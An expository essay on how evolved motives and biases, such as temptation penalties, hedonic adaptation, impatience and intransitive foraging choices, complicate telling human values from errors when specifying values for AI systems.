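# Evolved biases and the problem of specifying human values

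## Coherent preferences and the problem of telling values from errors

People inherit many habits of wanting and choosing that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. These habits do not produce one consistent ranking of outcomes, and psychologists and economists call many of them biases. Anyone who wants to specify human values precisely enough for a machine or other formal system to act on them must decide which habits are mistakes and which are part of what people care about. Researchers in decision theory, evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on this question.

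A story about a bowl of cashews illustrates the problem of telling values from errors. As a graduate student, the economist Richard Thaler put the bowl out before a dinner party for fellow economics students, who quickly ate half of it. He took the rest away to the pantry. When he came back, everyone thanked him, and then they began to wonder why. Economics takes it as basic that more options are never worse than fewer, because one can always turn down the extra option, and any guest could have stopped eating with the bowl still on the table. In the version of his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges* (2017), published by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Thaler says the guests were obviously afraid that they would eat too many if the nuts stayed within reach.

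The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, spell out the ranking behind this kind of gratitude. The grateful person would most like to have no cashews in sight, would next prefer to have them there and eat them, and would least like to look at them without eating.

It is unclear what the guests value, and therefore what a machine meant to serve them should do. If it goes by what they reach for, it will refill the bowl all evening, but if it goes by their thanks, it will take the bowl away and perhaps never serve nuts again, even though no guest asked for that.

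### What coherence requires

In decision theory, to prefer A to B is to find A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many economists instead use the word for the choice itself. By that definition, the guests preferred every nut they ate, and there was nothing for them to be wrong about. But if a preference is a judgement that explains choices, a person can choose against it.

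A utility function assigns every outcome a number so that the agent prefers options with a higher expected number (the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities). We can find these numbers using lotteries. For a guest with the ranking above, we can give "no bowl" the number 1 and "bowl in view, nothing eaten" the number 0. We then offer the guest a choice between eating from the bowl for certain and a lottery over the other two outcomes, and adjust the chance of "no bowl" until the guest finds the two equally good. If that happens at three quarters, eating has a utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, so using 5 and 1 instead of 1 and 0 would give eating a utility of 4 but represent the same preferences.

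Such numbers exist only for preferences that hang together. These are the usual conditions, with two further ones that matter for the cashews.

| Condition | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | Cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
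| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Refuses every gamble that could end in death, however unlikely, for a gain of $10 |
| Independence axiom for lotteries | Mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options does not change the preference between them | Prefers an apple to an orange, but a 50% chance of an orange to a 50% chance of an apple |
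| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding or removing a third option does not change the preference between the first two | Takes the smaller of two slices of cake, but the larger of those two once a third, still larger slice is on the plate |
| Consistency over time | The person later follows the plan made earlier, unless something new has come to light | Plans to wait for two apples on day 366 and then takes one apple on day 365 |

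The first four conditions are the axioms of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four, the person can be described as maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. No such function exists for preferences that break an axiom. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is not among the axioms because the theorem starts from one fixed ranking, which a third option cannot change. Consistency over time is not included because the theorem concerns a single moment.

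The theorem puts no limit on what a person may want, and it does not show that anybody has coherent preferences. In the Chicago Booth text, Thaler reports urging his business students to choose by expected utility, but adds that people do not choose that way. Violations are common in experiments. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 36 subjects chose between a larger, later reward and a smaller, earlier one, and 34 of them switched to the smaller reward when both delays became shorter.

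The best-known violation of the independence axiom goes back to the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. But when the prize on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, leaving a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Under the axiom, this change should not affect their choice, because the 66 tickets pay the same in both options before and after it.

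Many people who choose this way see nothing wrong with it. Ending up with nothing feels worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain. If regret counts as part of the outcome, the two choices no longer involve the same outcomes and the breach disappears. The polite guest's choice of cake is even easier to defend, because that guest cares about not taking the biggest slice.

The cashew case can be repaired in the same way. If the only outcomes are eating and not eating, the guests prefer not eating when the bowl is in the pantry and eating when it is on the table. A finer description gives three outcomes in a transitive order, which the numbers worked out above represent. The philosopher John Broome defends this sort of re-description. The drawback, according to the encyclopedia, is that a sufficiently inventive person can make any pattern of choice fit the axioms this way, so the axioms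 no longer rule anything out.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Without such a limit, any preferences could be made coherent by distinguishing outcomes more finely. But applying the limit requires knowing whether it is rational to mind an uneaten cashew, which is roughly the question the guests wanted to answer.

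### What incoherence can cost

The standard reason for wanting coherent preferences is that incoherent ones can cost a person money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, owns A, and will pay 1 to swap any item for one they prefer. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a payment of 1, then B for C and A for B at the same price. The person accepts each trade and ends up with A again, but 3 poorer. The trader can then repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump.

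Cycles of this kind need not be silly. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic chooses by prestige when the salaries are close and by money when they are far apart, and so prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. If the dean takes a $20 bribe for each switch, the academic can end up back at the first offer after paying $60.

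An obvious objection is that a person who foresees the whole series of swaps would stop early. Working backwards, the owner of A can tell that the second swap will lead to the third, and so back to A after three payments. It is better to stop after the first swap, having paid once for C, which the owner does prefer to A. Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The trader first offers to let the owner keep A for a fee, with no further offers. An owner who declines is offered a swap of A for B and, after declining that, a swap of A for C. The owner would accept C at the last offer. Knowing this, the owner would accept B at the second, since they prefer B to C. The first offer is therefore in effect a choice between keeping A for a fee and ending up with B. Because the owner prefers A to B by more than the fee, they pay to keep A, which they could have kept for free by declining all three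 offers.

I find no gap in the logic of the rearranged pump, but its use for describing someone's values is limited.

 It shows that the circle has to break somewhere, and gives no hint about which of the three preferences to drop.

The dinner guests' preferences are not circular, but a host could charge them as well, because they would pay to have the bowl taken away and so lose an option. Thaler compares them to Odysseus, who had his men tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to deny that this was wise, given how Odysseus expected himself to act. Some philosophers still hold that he was not fully rational over time, because he would have done better to sail past unbound and carry on home, and only his own later preferences prevented this.

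### Where the features come from

A bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard. Random errors cancel out over many choices but biases do not, so watching the guests at a hundred more dinners would not resolve the puzzle. Whether a bias is also a mistake depends on the standard. In one of Thaler's examples, Americans tend to guess that gun homicides outnumber gun suicides, because homicides get more publicity and come to mind more readily. Death records show that this guess is wrong, since suicides are about twice as common, but there is no comparable record of how much a person ought to want a cashew.

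Biology offers an explanation of why people want what they do, but it doesn't settle whether those desires are values or errors. Natural selection works mostly by small changes. If a mutation makes its carriers like fatty food slightly more, and they leave more descendants in their environment, the stronger liking spreads. The result is locally adaptive, meaning that it does better than similar variants in that environment, though a very different design might do better still. Samuelson and Swinkels write that evolution need not find perfect solutions, "just ones that are not easily improved upon". Selection favors desires that are consistent with one another only if inconsistency reduces the number of descendants.

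A feature with this kind of history may be an adaptation, meaning that it spread because of what it did for its carriers. It may instead be a by-product, which had no benefit of its own but came with something useful, as the redness of blood came with the chemistry that carries oxygen. Or it may be a mismatch, meaning an adaptation to conditions that no longer exist, such as an appetite suited to scarcity in someone who now has plenty of food. Each explanation could apply to the cashews. The craving could be an old adaptation that now misfires, and the annoyance of leaving a nut uneaten could be a side effect of whatever fixes attention on food. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that the annoyance is itself an adaptation, which made up for our ancestors' poor information about when to eat.

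### Specifying, learning and extrapolating values

Value specification is stating what people value precisely enough for a formal system to act on it. The direct way is to write the statement by hand. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a very capable machine will act as programmed, and that its program could match people's intentions poorly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more pessimistic about writing values down at all, arguing that people are unaware of most of the values they use to make decisions.

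Value learning leaves part of the specification to the machine, which infers what people value from what they do, say or choose. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents it as a proposed solution to the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour people would want. A solution may assume infinite computing power and any number of questions to a human. Even with these assumptions, the machine has to interpret conflicting behaviour, such as that of dinner guests who reach for the nuts and then are thankful when the nuts are removed.

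Most researchers have avoided this problem by making assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the usual ones: people roughly maximise expected utility, a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and those preferences adequately represent their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) surveyed papers on making AI systems act as people want. It found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values and 90% treated values as measurable, although the papers largely did not define "values".

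*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats a distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as targets for alignment. These targets can differ for the same person. A guest who says "pass the nuts" has given an instruction. The same guest may intend to take only a handful, prefer to go on eating once the bowl arrives, have an interest in keeping an appetite for dinner, and value self-control.

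Extrapolating people's values means working out what they would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or after longer reflection. A value learner tries to find out what the guests want now, while someone extrapolating their values tries to work out what they would want after reading up on nutrition and thinking it over. They might want to eat fewer nuts, or to eat more nuts and feel less guilty. Extrapolation therefore requires a view about which changes of mind are improvements.

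Researchers often decide what counts as an error early, in a single sentence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. It grants that biases serve a purpose, since they trade accuracy for speed, but assumes that people have true preferences that their biased answers may obscure.

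*Human errors, human values*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, shows how hard it is to find a principle for telling values from errors. People want to punish criminals even when there is a painless and cheaper way to prevent crime. Most readers of an earlier post had agreed that this desire is an error, because it evolved to reduce crime and reasoning can now do that better. But the desire for sex evolved for reproduction, and there are more efficient ways to reproduce than spending years looking for partners in bars. By the same argument, that desire is also an error, yet few people would want it erased. The post concludes that trying to build machines that encode human values is pointless until someone has a general procedure for telling the two apart. Some researchers doubt that such a procedure exists.

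Without one, a designer can err in either direction. A system that copies a feature of human choice may entrench a mistake. The post makes this complaint about a 2009 program that reproduced most people's refusal to push one person in front of a trolley to save five, and treats the program as a good reasoning system crippled by human irrationality. A system that removes the feature may delete something people care about. Those who think the refusal to push is right would say that a "corrected" program had done this.

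## Why natural selection builds motives that depend on context

Samuelson and Swinkels prove in their model that an animal that wanted only descendants, and understood exactly which acts would produce them, would leave more of them than a rival with a taste for food or sex. People have such tastes because nobody has that understanding. A random sexual encounter leads to a birth only about 2% of the time, and the odds vary with the partner's age and health. Vitamin A affects health through a chain of causes that no forager could have worked out, but selection can strengthen a liking for carrots without anyone understanding why they are healthy, just as it can strengthen a liking for fatty food.

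A desire of this kind is a proxy motive, meaning a desire for something that was associated with reproductive success in the past, such as sweetness or high status, rather than for reproductive success itself.

People could not acquire these tastes by counting their own children, because they have too few. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A produces one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these odds. Someone tries each option once, sticks with whichever produced more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. That person settles on the worse option a third of the time, and so can expect about 1.56 children from the final choice. Someone born with a liking for A can expect 1.67, so natural selection favors the inborn liking.

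Inheriting the acts themselves would not work either, because the right act depends on local conditions. A taste for a varied diet can stay useful for thousands of generations, while the best place to find each food may change from one year to the next. Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm who cannot watch the manager work and so writes a contract that rewards results. In evolution, though, nobody designs the contract, and variants that leave more descendants replace the others.

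Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticizes earlier versions of this argument, which the economist Arthur Robson published between 1996 and 2002. In one version, an ancestor faces two options of unknown value, tallies how much satisfaction each has given, and then commits to the one with the higher tally. Vromen sees no evidence that our ancestors faced such a problem, and doubts that they could have kept the tally. Vromen also sees no evidence that they competed with creatures whose genes fix every choice, as Robson's story assumes. A creature that tallies satisfaction already has utilities, so Robson's argument may explain why using them cleverly was an advantage, but not where they came from.

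The objection about origins seems right to me. It also applies to the later models, because they all start from a creature that already pursues what it likes. They can still explain which likings would spread among such creatures.

### The best taste corrects errors in close calls

Samuelson and Swinkels work out how strong a taste should be. In their model, a person can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. Accepting leads to success with probability *p* and rejecting with probability *q*, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The person sees only clues to these probabilities and uses a single rule to turn all the clues into estimates, however reliable each clue is.

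Success is worth 1 to the person, failure is worth 0, and accepting adds *y* whatever the outcome. Accepting is therefore worth *y* plus the person's estimate of *p*, and rejecting is worth their estimate of *q*. If *d* is the estimate of *p* minus the estimate of *q*, the person accepts whenever *y* + *d* is greater than 0.

Selection acts on *y*. The person is exactly indifferent when *d* = −*y*. Suppose that on occasions like this, accepting would in fact raise the chance of success. Then people with a slightly larger *y* would accept on these occasions and leave more descendants. If accepting would lower the chance, people with a slightly smaller *y* would do better. The best *y* is the one at which neither change helps:

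E[*p* − *q* | *d* = −*y*] = 0

In words, the true expected difference is zero for a person who is just indifferent. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true expected difference never falls as the estimate rises. If people judged close calls correctly, the best *y* would be 0. They would eat because they understood that food keeps them alive, and would take no pleasure in it. On this account, any appetite is a sign that we misjudge the value of eating.

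The strength of a desire therefore does not measure how much good its object did our ancestors. Suppose the true expected difference is *a* + *bd*, where *d* is a person's estimate and *a* and *b* are both positive. The best push *y* is then *a*/*b*, which becomes very large as *b* approaches zero, that is, as the estimate becomes almost unrelated to the truth. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. We can resist for a few seconds before the urge becomes overwhelming, presumably because our ancestors hardly ever had good information that they should stop blinking. The strength of a desire also does not measure how badly people misjudge its object on average. They can overrate an option on average and still benefit from an extra push towards it, because the push changes their choice only when the options seem close.

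Better judgement would not generally make such tastes unnecessary. In one of the paper's examples, a person knows the exact value of accepting but gets only noise about the value of rejecting, which is always 1/3. The best *y* is then 1/3. A different rule for reading clues could bring the best *y* down to 0 in this case, but the same rule would go wrong in similar cases where rejecting had another value. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that giving people one rule for everything is unrealistic, but their argument holds as long as people have fewer rules than situations.

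### From hunting to the cashew bowl

People's judgments about the same food can be more reliable in some settings than in others. Someone who thinks a hunt is too dangerous is fairly likely to be right, because herds move and hunting conditions change within a lifetime, and hunters can see these changes. Someone who sees no need to eat the meat at hand is more likely to be wrong, because the risk of famine has been much more stable and several good years are poor evidence that it has gone away.

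Suppose, for illustration, that the true expected difference equals the estimate *d* for hunting and 0.5*d* + 0.1 for food in sight.

| Estimated difference *d* | True difference, hunting | Better choice | True difference, food in sight | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Hunt | 0.15 | Eat |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | Stay home | 0.05 | Eat |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | Stay home | 0 | Either |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | Stay home | −0.05 | Leave it |

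The best *y* is 0 for hunting and 0.2 for food in sight. But meat tastes the same in both cases, so a single *y* has to apply to both. The person goes on hunts that are too dangerous if it is 0.2, and passes up food that is worth eating if it is 0. A compromise of 0.1 leads to some mistakes of both kinds.

The problem is solved if leaving visible food uneaten makes the person feel worse. Let *y* be 0 and this penalty be 0.2. The person now eats visible food whenever *d* is above −0.2, as they should. Someone deciding whether to hunt sees no food, so they feel no penalty and go only when *d* is above 0. Samuelson and Swinkels show that such a penalty or bonus improves on a fixed taste unless the best *y* is the same in both situations.

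The same numbers fit the feelings of Thaler's dinner guests. Suppose a guest puts the chance of success at 0.8 without the cashews and 0.7 with them. While the bowl is on the table, eating is worth 0.7 and abstaining is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the guest eats. When the host moves the bowl to the pantry, the guest's utility rises to 0.8, so the guest is glad.

Another guest thinks that eating would lower the chance to 0.5. This guest leaves the nuts alone, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, but would still be 0.2 better off without the bowl. Thaler's explanation, that the guests feared eating too much, does not apply to someone who is sure of resisting. Samuelson and Swinkels make the same point about dieters, who may go out of their way to avoid rich food they know they would refuse.

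No single ranking fits the first guest's choices unless the sight of uneaten nuts counts as part of the outcome. The guest's behavior is an adaptive inconsistency, meaning a feature of motivation or choice that raised fitness in the environment where it evolved but violates an axiom of coherent preference.

Inferring from a strong temptation that our ancestors had poor information about its object would often be right, but the inference is unreliable. In one example where it works, not eating always gives a chance of 1/2, but the person's clue to that chance is noise. If the true value of eating varies between 3/8 and 3/4, and the person can see it, the best push towards eating is 3/8. If it varies between 1/8 and 1, which has the same average, the best push is only 1/8, because knowing the exact value is now more useful. But Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case where people need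 a push in the situation they understand better and none in the situation they understand less well.

One approach is to treat a strong feeling as evidence and ask how much it should count now. Pregnant women develop a distaste for some foods containing toxins that can cross the placenta, and heeding it made sense long before anyone knew the reason. An urge to put on 20 pounds before winter should count for less, because few people who feel it today face famine. Someone can understand that sex evolved to be enjoyable because it leads to reproduction and still not want children.

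An evolutionary explanation of the craving for cashews doesn't settle whether taking the bowl away helped the guests. The craving no longer served survival, because nobody at the party was going to starve. But the discomfort of looking at uneaten nuts was real whatever its origin, and taking the bowl away ended it. Someone could call the craving an error and still count the relief as a benefit.

Samuelson and Swinkels rely on introspection and everyday observations, such as cookie shops that send the smell of baking through a mall, rather than on experiments. The numbers a real forager faced are unknown, so Vromen's complaint about missing evidence applies here too. Vromen also complains that Robson ignores specialised mechanisms. Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind has separate mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats, each of which responds only to its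 own kind of input. This view fits the temptation model better than it fits Robson's work, because a penalty that only visible food triggers is already such a mechanism.

### What genes can specify

The temptation model requires genes that can attach a feeling to the sight of food. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can do this for sights and smells but not for most things people think about.

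Turner starts with artificial neural networks. Engineers who want an AI system to value trees cannot write a program in advance that looks inside the system and counts the trees it believes exist, because they don't know where in the network the concept of a tree will form. The same problem applies to genes and brains. People learn the concept of death, and it probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain. If so, genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks of death and then produces fear. Turner says the same about circuits for noticing a sunk cost (money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered), thinking about one's family, or judging that someone has higher status. Signals from the senses, however, arrive at predictable places, so a circuit connected to cells in the retina could respond to cute faces, for example.

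Concepts may form at predictable places relative to one another, so that the concept of a person always lies in the same direction from the brain's edge detectors. Turner replies that people born blind care about others even though their brains have very different functional areas. Turner first put the chance of some workaround for caring about other people at under 4%. After talking with another researcher, Turner gave an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered this to 3%.

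This argument does not rule out the temptation penalty. Samuelson and Swinkels apply it only to options that reliably stimulate the senses, and people can see and smell a bowl of nuts without having learned the word "cashew". The desire for status is harder to explain. If Turner is right, genes did not specify it directly, and people must develop it from simpler rewards as they learn. The sunk-cost fallacy would also come from the way people learn in general. It might then be a by-product that never raised anyone's fitness, in which case it would be a mistake to look for its ancestral purpose.

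*The heritability of human values* criticizes the wider theory that Turner helped to develop. One commenter on the paper guesses that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

Readers of Turner's post suggested ways genes could influence learned concepts indirectly. One pointed out that animals were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before they had complex brains. The control systems they relied on then still produce bodily signals such as hunger, and genes could tie later learning to those signals. Another reader described imprinting, in which a young bird's crude inborn detector picks out roughly the right object early in life, usually its mother, and a learned concept then takes over. This works without genes specifying where the brain stores the concept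 "mother", but it sometimes fails, as when a gosling follows a human.

I think these replies weaken the conclusion that genes cannot produce motives for complex goals, but they don't refute Turner's point about direct access. They also suggest that inherited motives are only as precise as the cues that trigger them.

Fear of snakes shows how this might work. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people fear snakes more than mushrooms, and imagine a swamp where 1 visit in 1,000 ends in a fatal bite and the rest are uneventful. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but the illness warns most people to stop eating it. People who wrongly believe the swamp is safe get no warning before the fatal bite, so a fear that persists despite reassurance is useful there. According to a comment on Turner's post, recent research suggests that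 people inherit a tendency to notice snake-like shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn, rather than the fear itself. The eye could supply that cue without any inborn concept of a snake.

### Why people mispredict how they will feel

People who think about moving to California expect the weather to make them much happier, but a 1998 study by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives. The Michigan students expected those in Los Angeles to be more satisfied. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which is the satisfaction that follows.

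In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) derive the gap between these two kinds of utility from two constraints. First, pleasure depends on physical processes in the brain, so it has a maximum and a minimum, and they therefore limit utility to a range from 0 to 1. Second, people cannot reliably tell apart options whose expected utilities are very close.

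The limits on pleasure would do no harm to someone who could notice any difference in pleasure, however small, because they could rank any number of outcomes between 0 and 1. But if people miss small differences and the scale has to cover everything from starvation to plenty, the differences between today's options may be too small to notice. It is better for utility to rise steeply over the outcomes likely today and stay nearly flat elsewhere. Robson and Robalino compare this to a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only when its range is about right.

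The right range depends on what has already happened. In Robson and Samuelson's model, a person makes one choice, sees how it turns out, and then makes another, with a separate utility function for each choice. When errors of perception are very small, the best function for each choice is a step, worth 0 below some level of total fitness and 1 above it. Expected utility still rises smoothly, because luck affects the outcome. For the first choice, the step is at the total fitness that the best choices would produce on average. For the second choice, the step is at the fitness the person has already obtained plus what the best second choice would add on average.

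Suppose the best first choice yields 5 on average and the best second choice yields 3. The step starts at 8, the expected total. If the first choice yields 7, the step moves to 10, and a final total of 9, which would have felt like a success before, now feels like a failure. If the first choice yields only 3, the step moves down to 6, and a total of 7 feels like a success instead of a failure. On average, both good and bad outcomes matter less to people than they had expected.

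In a simple version of the model, people have a reason to choose well only because they don't foresee these adjustments. After any first choice, the step moves so that the person has an even chance of ending up above it. Someone who knew this would expect the same satisfaction from every option.

These people's choices satisfy the usual axioms, provided the errors of perception are small enough. Unlike the cashew guests' inconsistency, theirs is between their choices and their later feelings. Someone who tried to learn their values from their choices alone would find a utility function that fits those choices, but would not learn that the people were later disappointed.

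Some psychologists conclude that people would decide better if they based their choices on experienced utility. Robson and Samuelson reply that, in their model, this could only lower fitness. They add that people have no duty to maximise fitness, but they see little reason to prefer experienced utility to any other standard once fitness is given up. Their reply undermines one argument for correcting people's choices, but it doesn't show that the choices should be left alone.

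Robson and Samuelson (2026) return to the problem in their book *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, which Cambridge University Press scheduled for about 30 September 2026. It has chapters on impatience, risk and adaptive utility. According to the publisher's description, a hedonic view of utility, which ties it to pleasure, raises challenges for welfare economics.

Turner's argument is a bigger problem for this model than for the cashew example, because the model attaches utility to total fitness, which no sense organ detects. Robson and Samuelson allow for stand-ins such as food and status, but then the model depends on how well the brain can track those.

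### Getting used to better things

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of satisfaction to drift back towards its old level after circumstances improve or worsen. Robson and Robalino explain it with a model in which a person sorts outcomes into a few bins. The person can tell which of two outcomes is better only if they fall into different bins, and otherwise guesses. A single dividing line works best at the median outcome, and the person then chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. With nine lines, each of the ten bins should hold a tenth of the outcomes, and the error rate falls to 5%.

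A simple rule moves the lines between bins to the right places. Whenever an outcome lands in a bin, the bin shrinks slightly, so the person comes to distinguish more finely among common outcomes. Robson and Robalino simulated this rule with nine lines over 100,000 periods and made the outcomes permanently better after period 20,000. Average utility jumped and then fell back to its original level.

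When outcomes keep improving, the lines used to judge them lag behind, so each new outcome is, on average, good news. Robson and Robalino suggest that this is why people like rising incomes. They cite a study of airline pilots and intercity bus drivers, whose wages rose with years of service even though training on the job did not seem to explain the increase. A preference for growth is one possible reason.

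An experiment on two monkeys gives some evidence that the brain physically represents utilities of this kind. Researchers offered the monkeys gambles for fruit juice and worked out a utility function for each monkey from its choices. When a monkey then received juice unexpectedly, the firing rates of its dopamine neurons closely followed the same curve. This doesn't show that the firing is what satisfaction feels like, and Robson and Robalino describe the link to reported happiness as tentative.

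Adaptation makes it hard to use satisfaction as a measure of what people value. If hosts everywhere stopped serving cashews, or served twice as many, guests might soon be as satisfied as before.

### Impatience and risk

Evolution can also explain some impatience. In a growing population, a child born this year adds more to a family's share of the future population than a child born next year, because it can start having children sooner. A parent who waits may also die before next year. If the population grows by a factor λ each year and a parent survives the year with probability *S*, Robson and Robalino show that one child now is worth λ/*S* children a year later. Over most of human history the population hardly grew, so λ was close to 1. If 2% of parents die each year, people should then discount the future by about 2% a year, which is less than many estimates of actual impatience.

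Rare disasters could explain the gap. Robson and Robalino calculate that a population would grow by about 5.5% a year if women had children between the ages of 15 and 45 at rates recorded among the Ache, former hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, and nobody died before 45. Deaths must have cancelled this growth. Ordinary deaths account for about two percentage points, and a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that only 3% of people survive would account for the rest. If disasters strike all ages alike, the discount rate in the model is the full 5.5%.

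Genetic evidence cited in support of the model suggests that somewhat less than a million years ago the ancestral human population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000. But the population then stayed near 1,000 for about 100,000 years, which does not resemble the brief, independent shocks in the model. The calculation shows that evolution could have produced a rate of about 5%, but does not establish whether it did.

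This theory explains impatience but not inconsistency over time. In the experiment on delayed rewards, nearly all the subjects switched to the smaller, earlier reward as both rewards came closer, which the theory does not predict. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest a reason for the switching. The pleasure of eating comes at once, while the effort and rewards of a hunt are spread over time. Much like the temptation penalty, extra weight on the present therefore pushes people to eat what is in front of them but has little effect on whether they hunt.

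How selection acts on risk-taking depends on whether individuals share the same luck. Suppose hypothetical asexual creatures each have either one or three offspring, with equal odds. If their luck is independent, a large population doubles every generation and grows about 1,000-fold in ten generations. If they all have one offspring in bad generations and three in good ones, ten generations split evenly between good and bad multiply the population by only 3⁵ = 243. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but selection favours those that avoid the shared risk. Standard expected utility theory, applied to a person's own outcomes, does not allow for such a preference.

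The prediction depends on how births and deaths are modeled. In a model with continuous time and no effect of age, the difference between shared and separate risks disappears. The difference usually returns when fertility or mortality depends on age, as they do in humans.

Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested the prediction in an experiment published in 2024. Subjects chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. They earned money for each box, but nothing if a laser aimed at a random height hit the stack. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. Subjects stacked 19.5 on average when playing alone, and fewer when the same laser shot decided the earnings of 30 other people, even when their choice did not affect those people. The extra caution disappeared when the others tended to win as the subject lost, so subjects were probably not just copying one another.

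This rare direct test of an evolutionary model of preferences supports the model. But the effect was small, about the size of the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women. One of the experimenters also co-wrote the survey that presents the theory. The theory concerns risks shared by a whole population, while the subjects shared theirs with 30 people in a laboratory. Connecting the two requires assuming that people apply an old aversion to shared disasters even in small groups, where it would have made almost no difference to their descendants.

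## Why a choice rule that maximises fitness can break the axioms of rational choice

The dinner guests were inconsistent because the sight of food stirred a feeling in them. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal without such feelings, and with perfect judgment about its food, can be just as inconsistent if it maximises its long-run rate of energy gain. The result requires that the foods available now help predict which foods will be available soon, and that different foods take different lengths of time to handle (catch, open and eat). While the animal is handling one item, it cannot take another.

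Their example has three foods.

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

In the original model, each food may disappear or reappear at any moment with some probability. Huneman and Martens (2017) use a simpler version in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*. Foods A and C always disappear after one unit of time, B never does, and a food that is missing at the start never appears later. We can then compare choices by the energy they provide over 20 units of time.

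An animal that finds A and B should take B, since four helpings of B bring in 32 and A only 20. Given B and C, it should take C and then B twice, for 34 rather than the 32 from B alone. But given only A and C, it should take A, which brings in 20. C would bring in 18 in half the time, but the animal would then have nothing more to eat. The best choices are therefore B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle. They also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the animal takes A over C when those are the only two foods, but C over A when B is also available. The same three choices are still best over a longer period of 40 units of time, by 64 to 52, 66 to 64 and 20 to 18.

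The cycle arises because eating takes time that the animal could have spent on other food. If other food would bring in *R* units of energy per unit of time, an item with energy *e* and handling time *h* is worth *e* − *hR*. When B is available, *R* is 1.6, so C is worth 18 − 16 = 2, B is worth 0 and A is worth −12. When B is missing, *R* is 0, so A is worth 20 and C only 18. The items would have a single ranking if *R* were the same on every menu. If handling times were equal, the same amount would be subtracted from every item on a menu, and the animal should take the one with the most energy.

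The University of Bristol's statement about the research, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, gives a human example. A small property developer buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. The houses take different lengths of time to renovate, so a third house can affect which of the other two is the better purchase.

### An unused option as insurance

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) had already shown another way that maximising fitness can produce cyclic choices. It models an animal that has to survive the winter. As Veit (2024) explains in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, the animal chooses among three ways of foraging that yield equally nutritious food but differ in the chance of success and the risk from predators. When its energy reserves are intermediate, its best choices are intransitive,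 because an option it doesn't use today may still save it later.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. An animal has two days to find one meal, and it hides once it has eaten. At a safe site, it finds food 50% of the time and never meets a predator. At a middling site, it finds food 60% of the time and dies 4% of the time. At a rich site, it finds food 90% of the time and dies 6% of the time. If it is still hungry on the second day, it should go to whichever available site has the best chance of food. Its chance of surviving both days then depends on where it goes first.

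| Sites available | Safe site first | Middling site first | Rich site first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and middling | 80% | 81.6% | – |
| Middling and rich | – | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| Safe and rich | 95% | – | 93.6% |
| All three | 95% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

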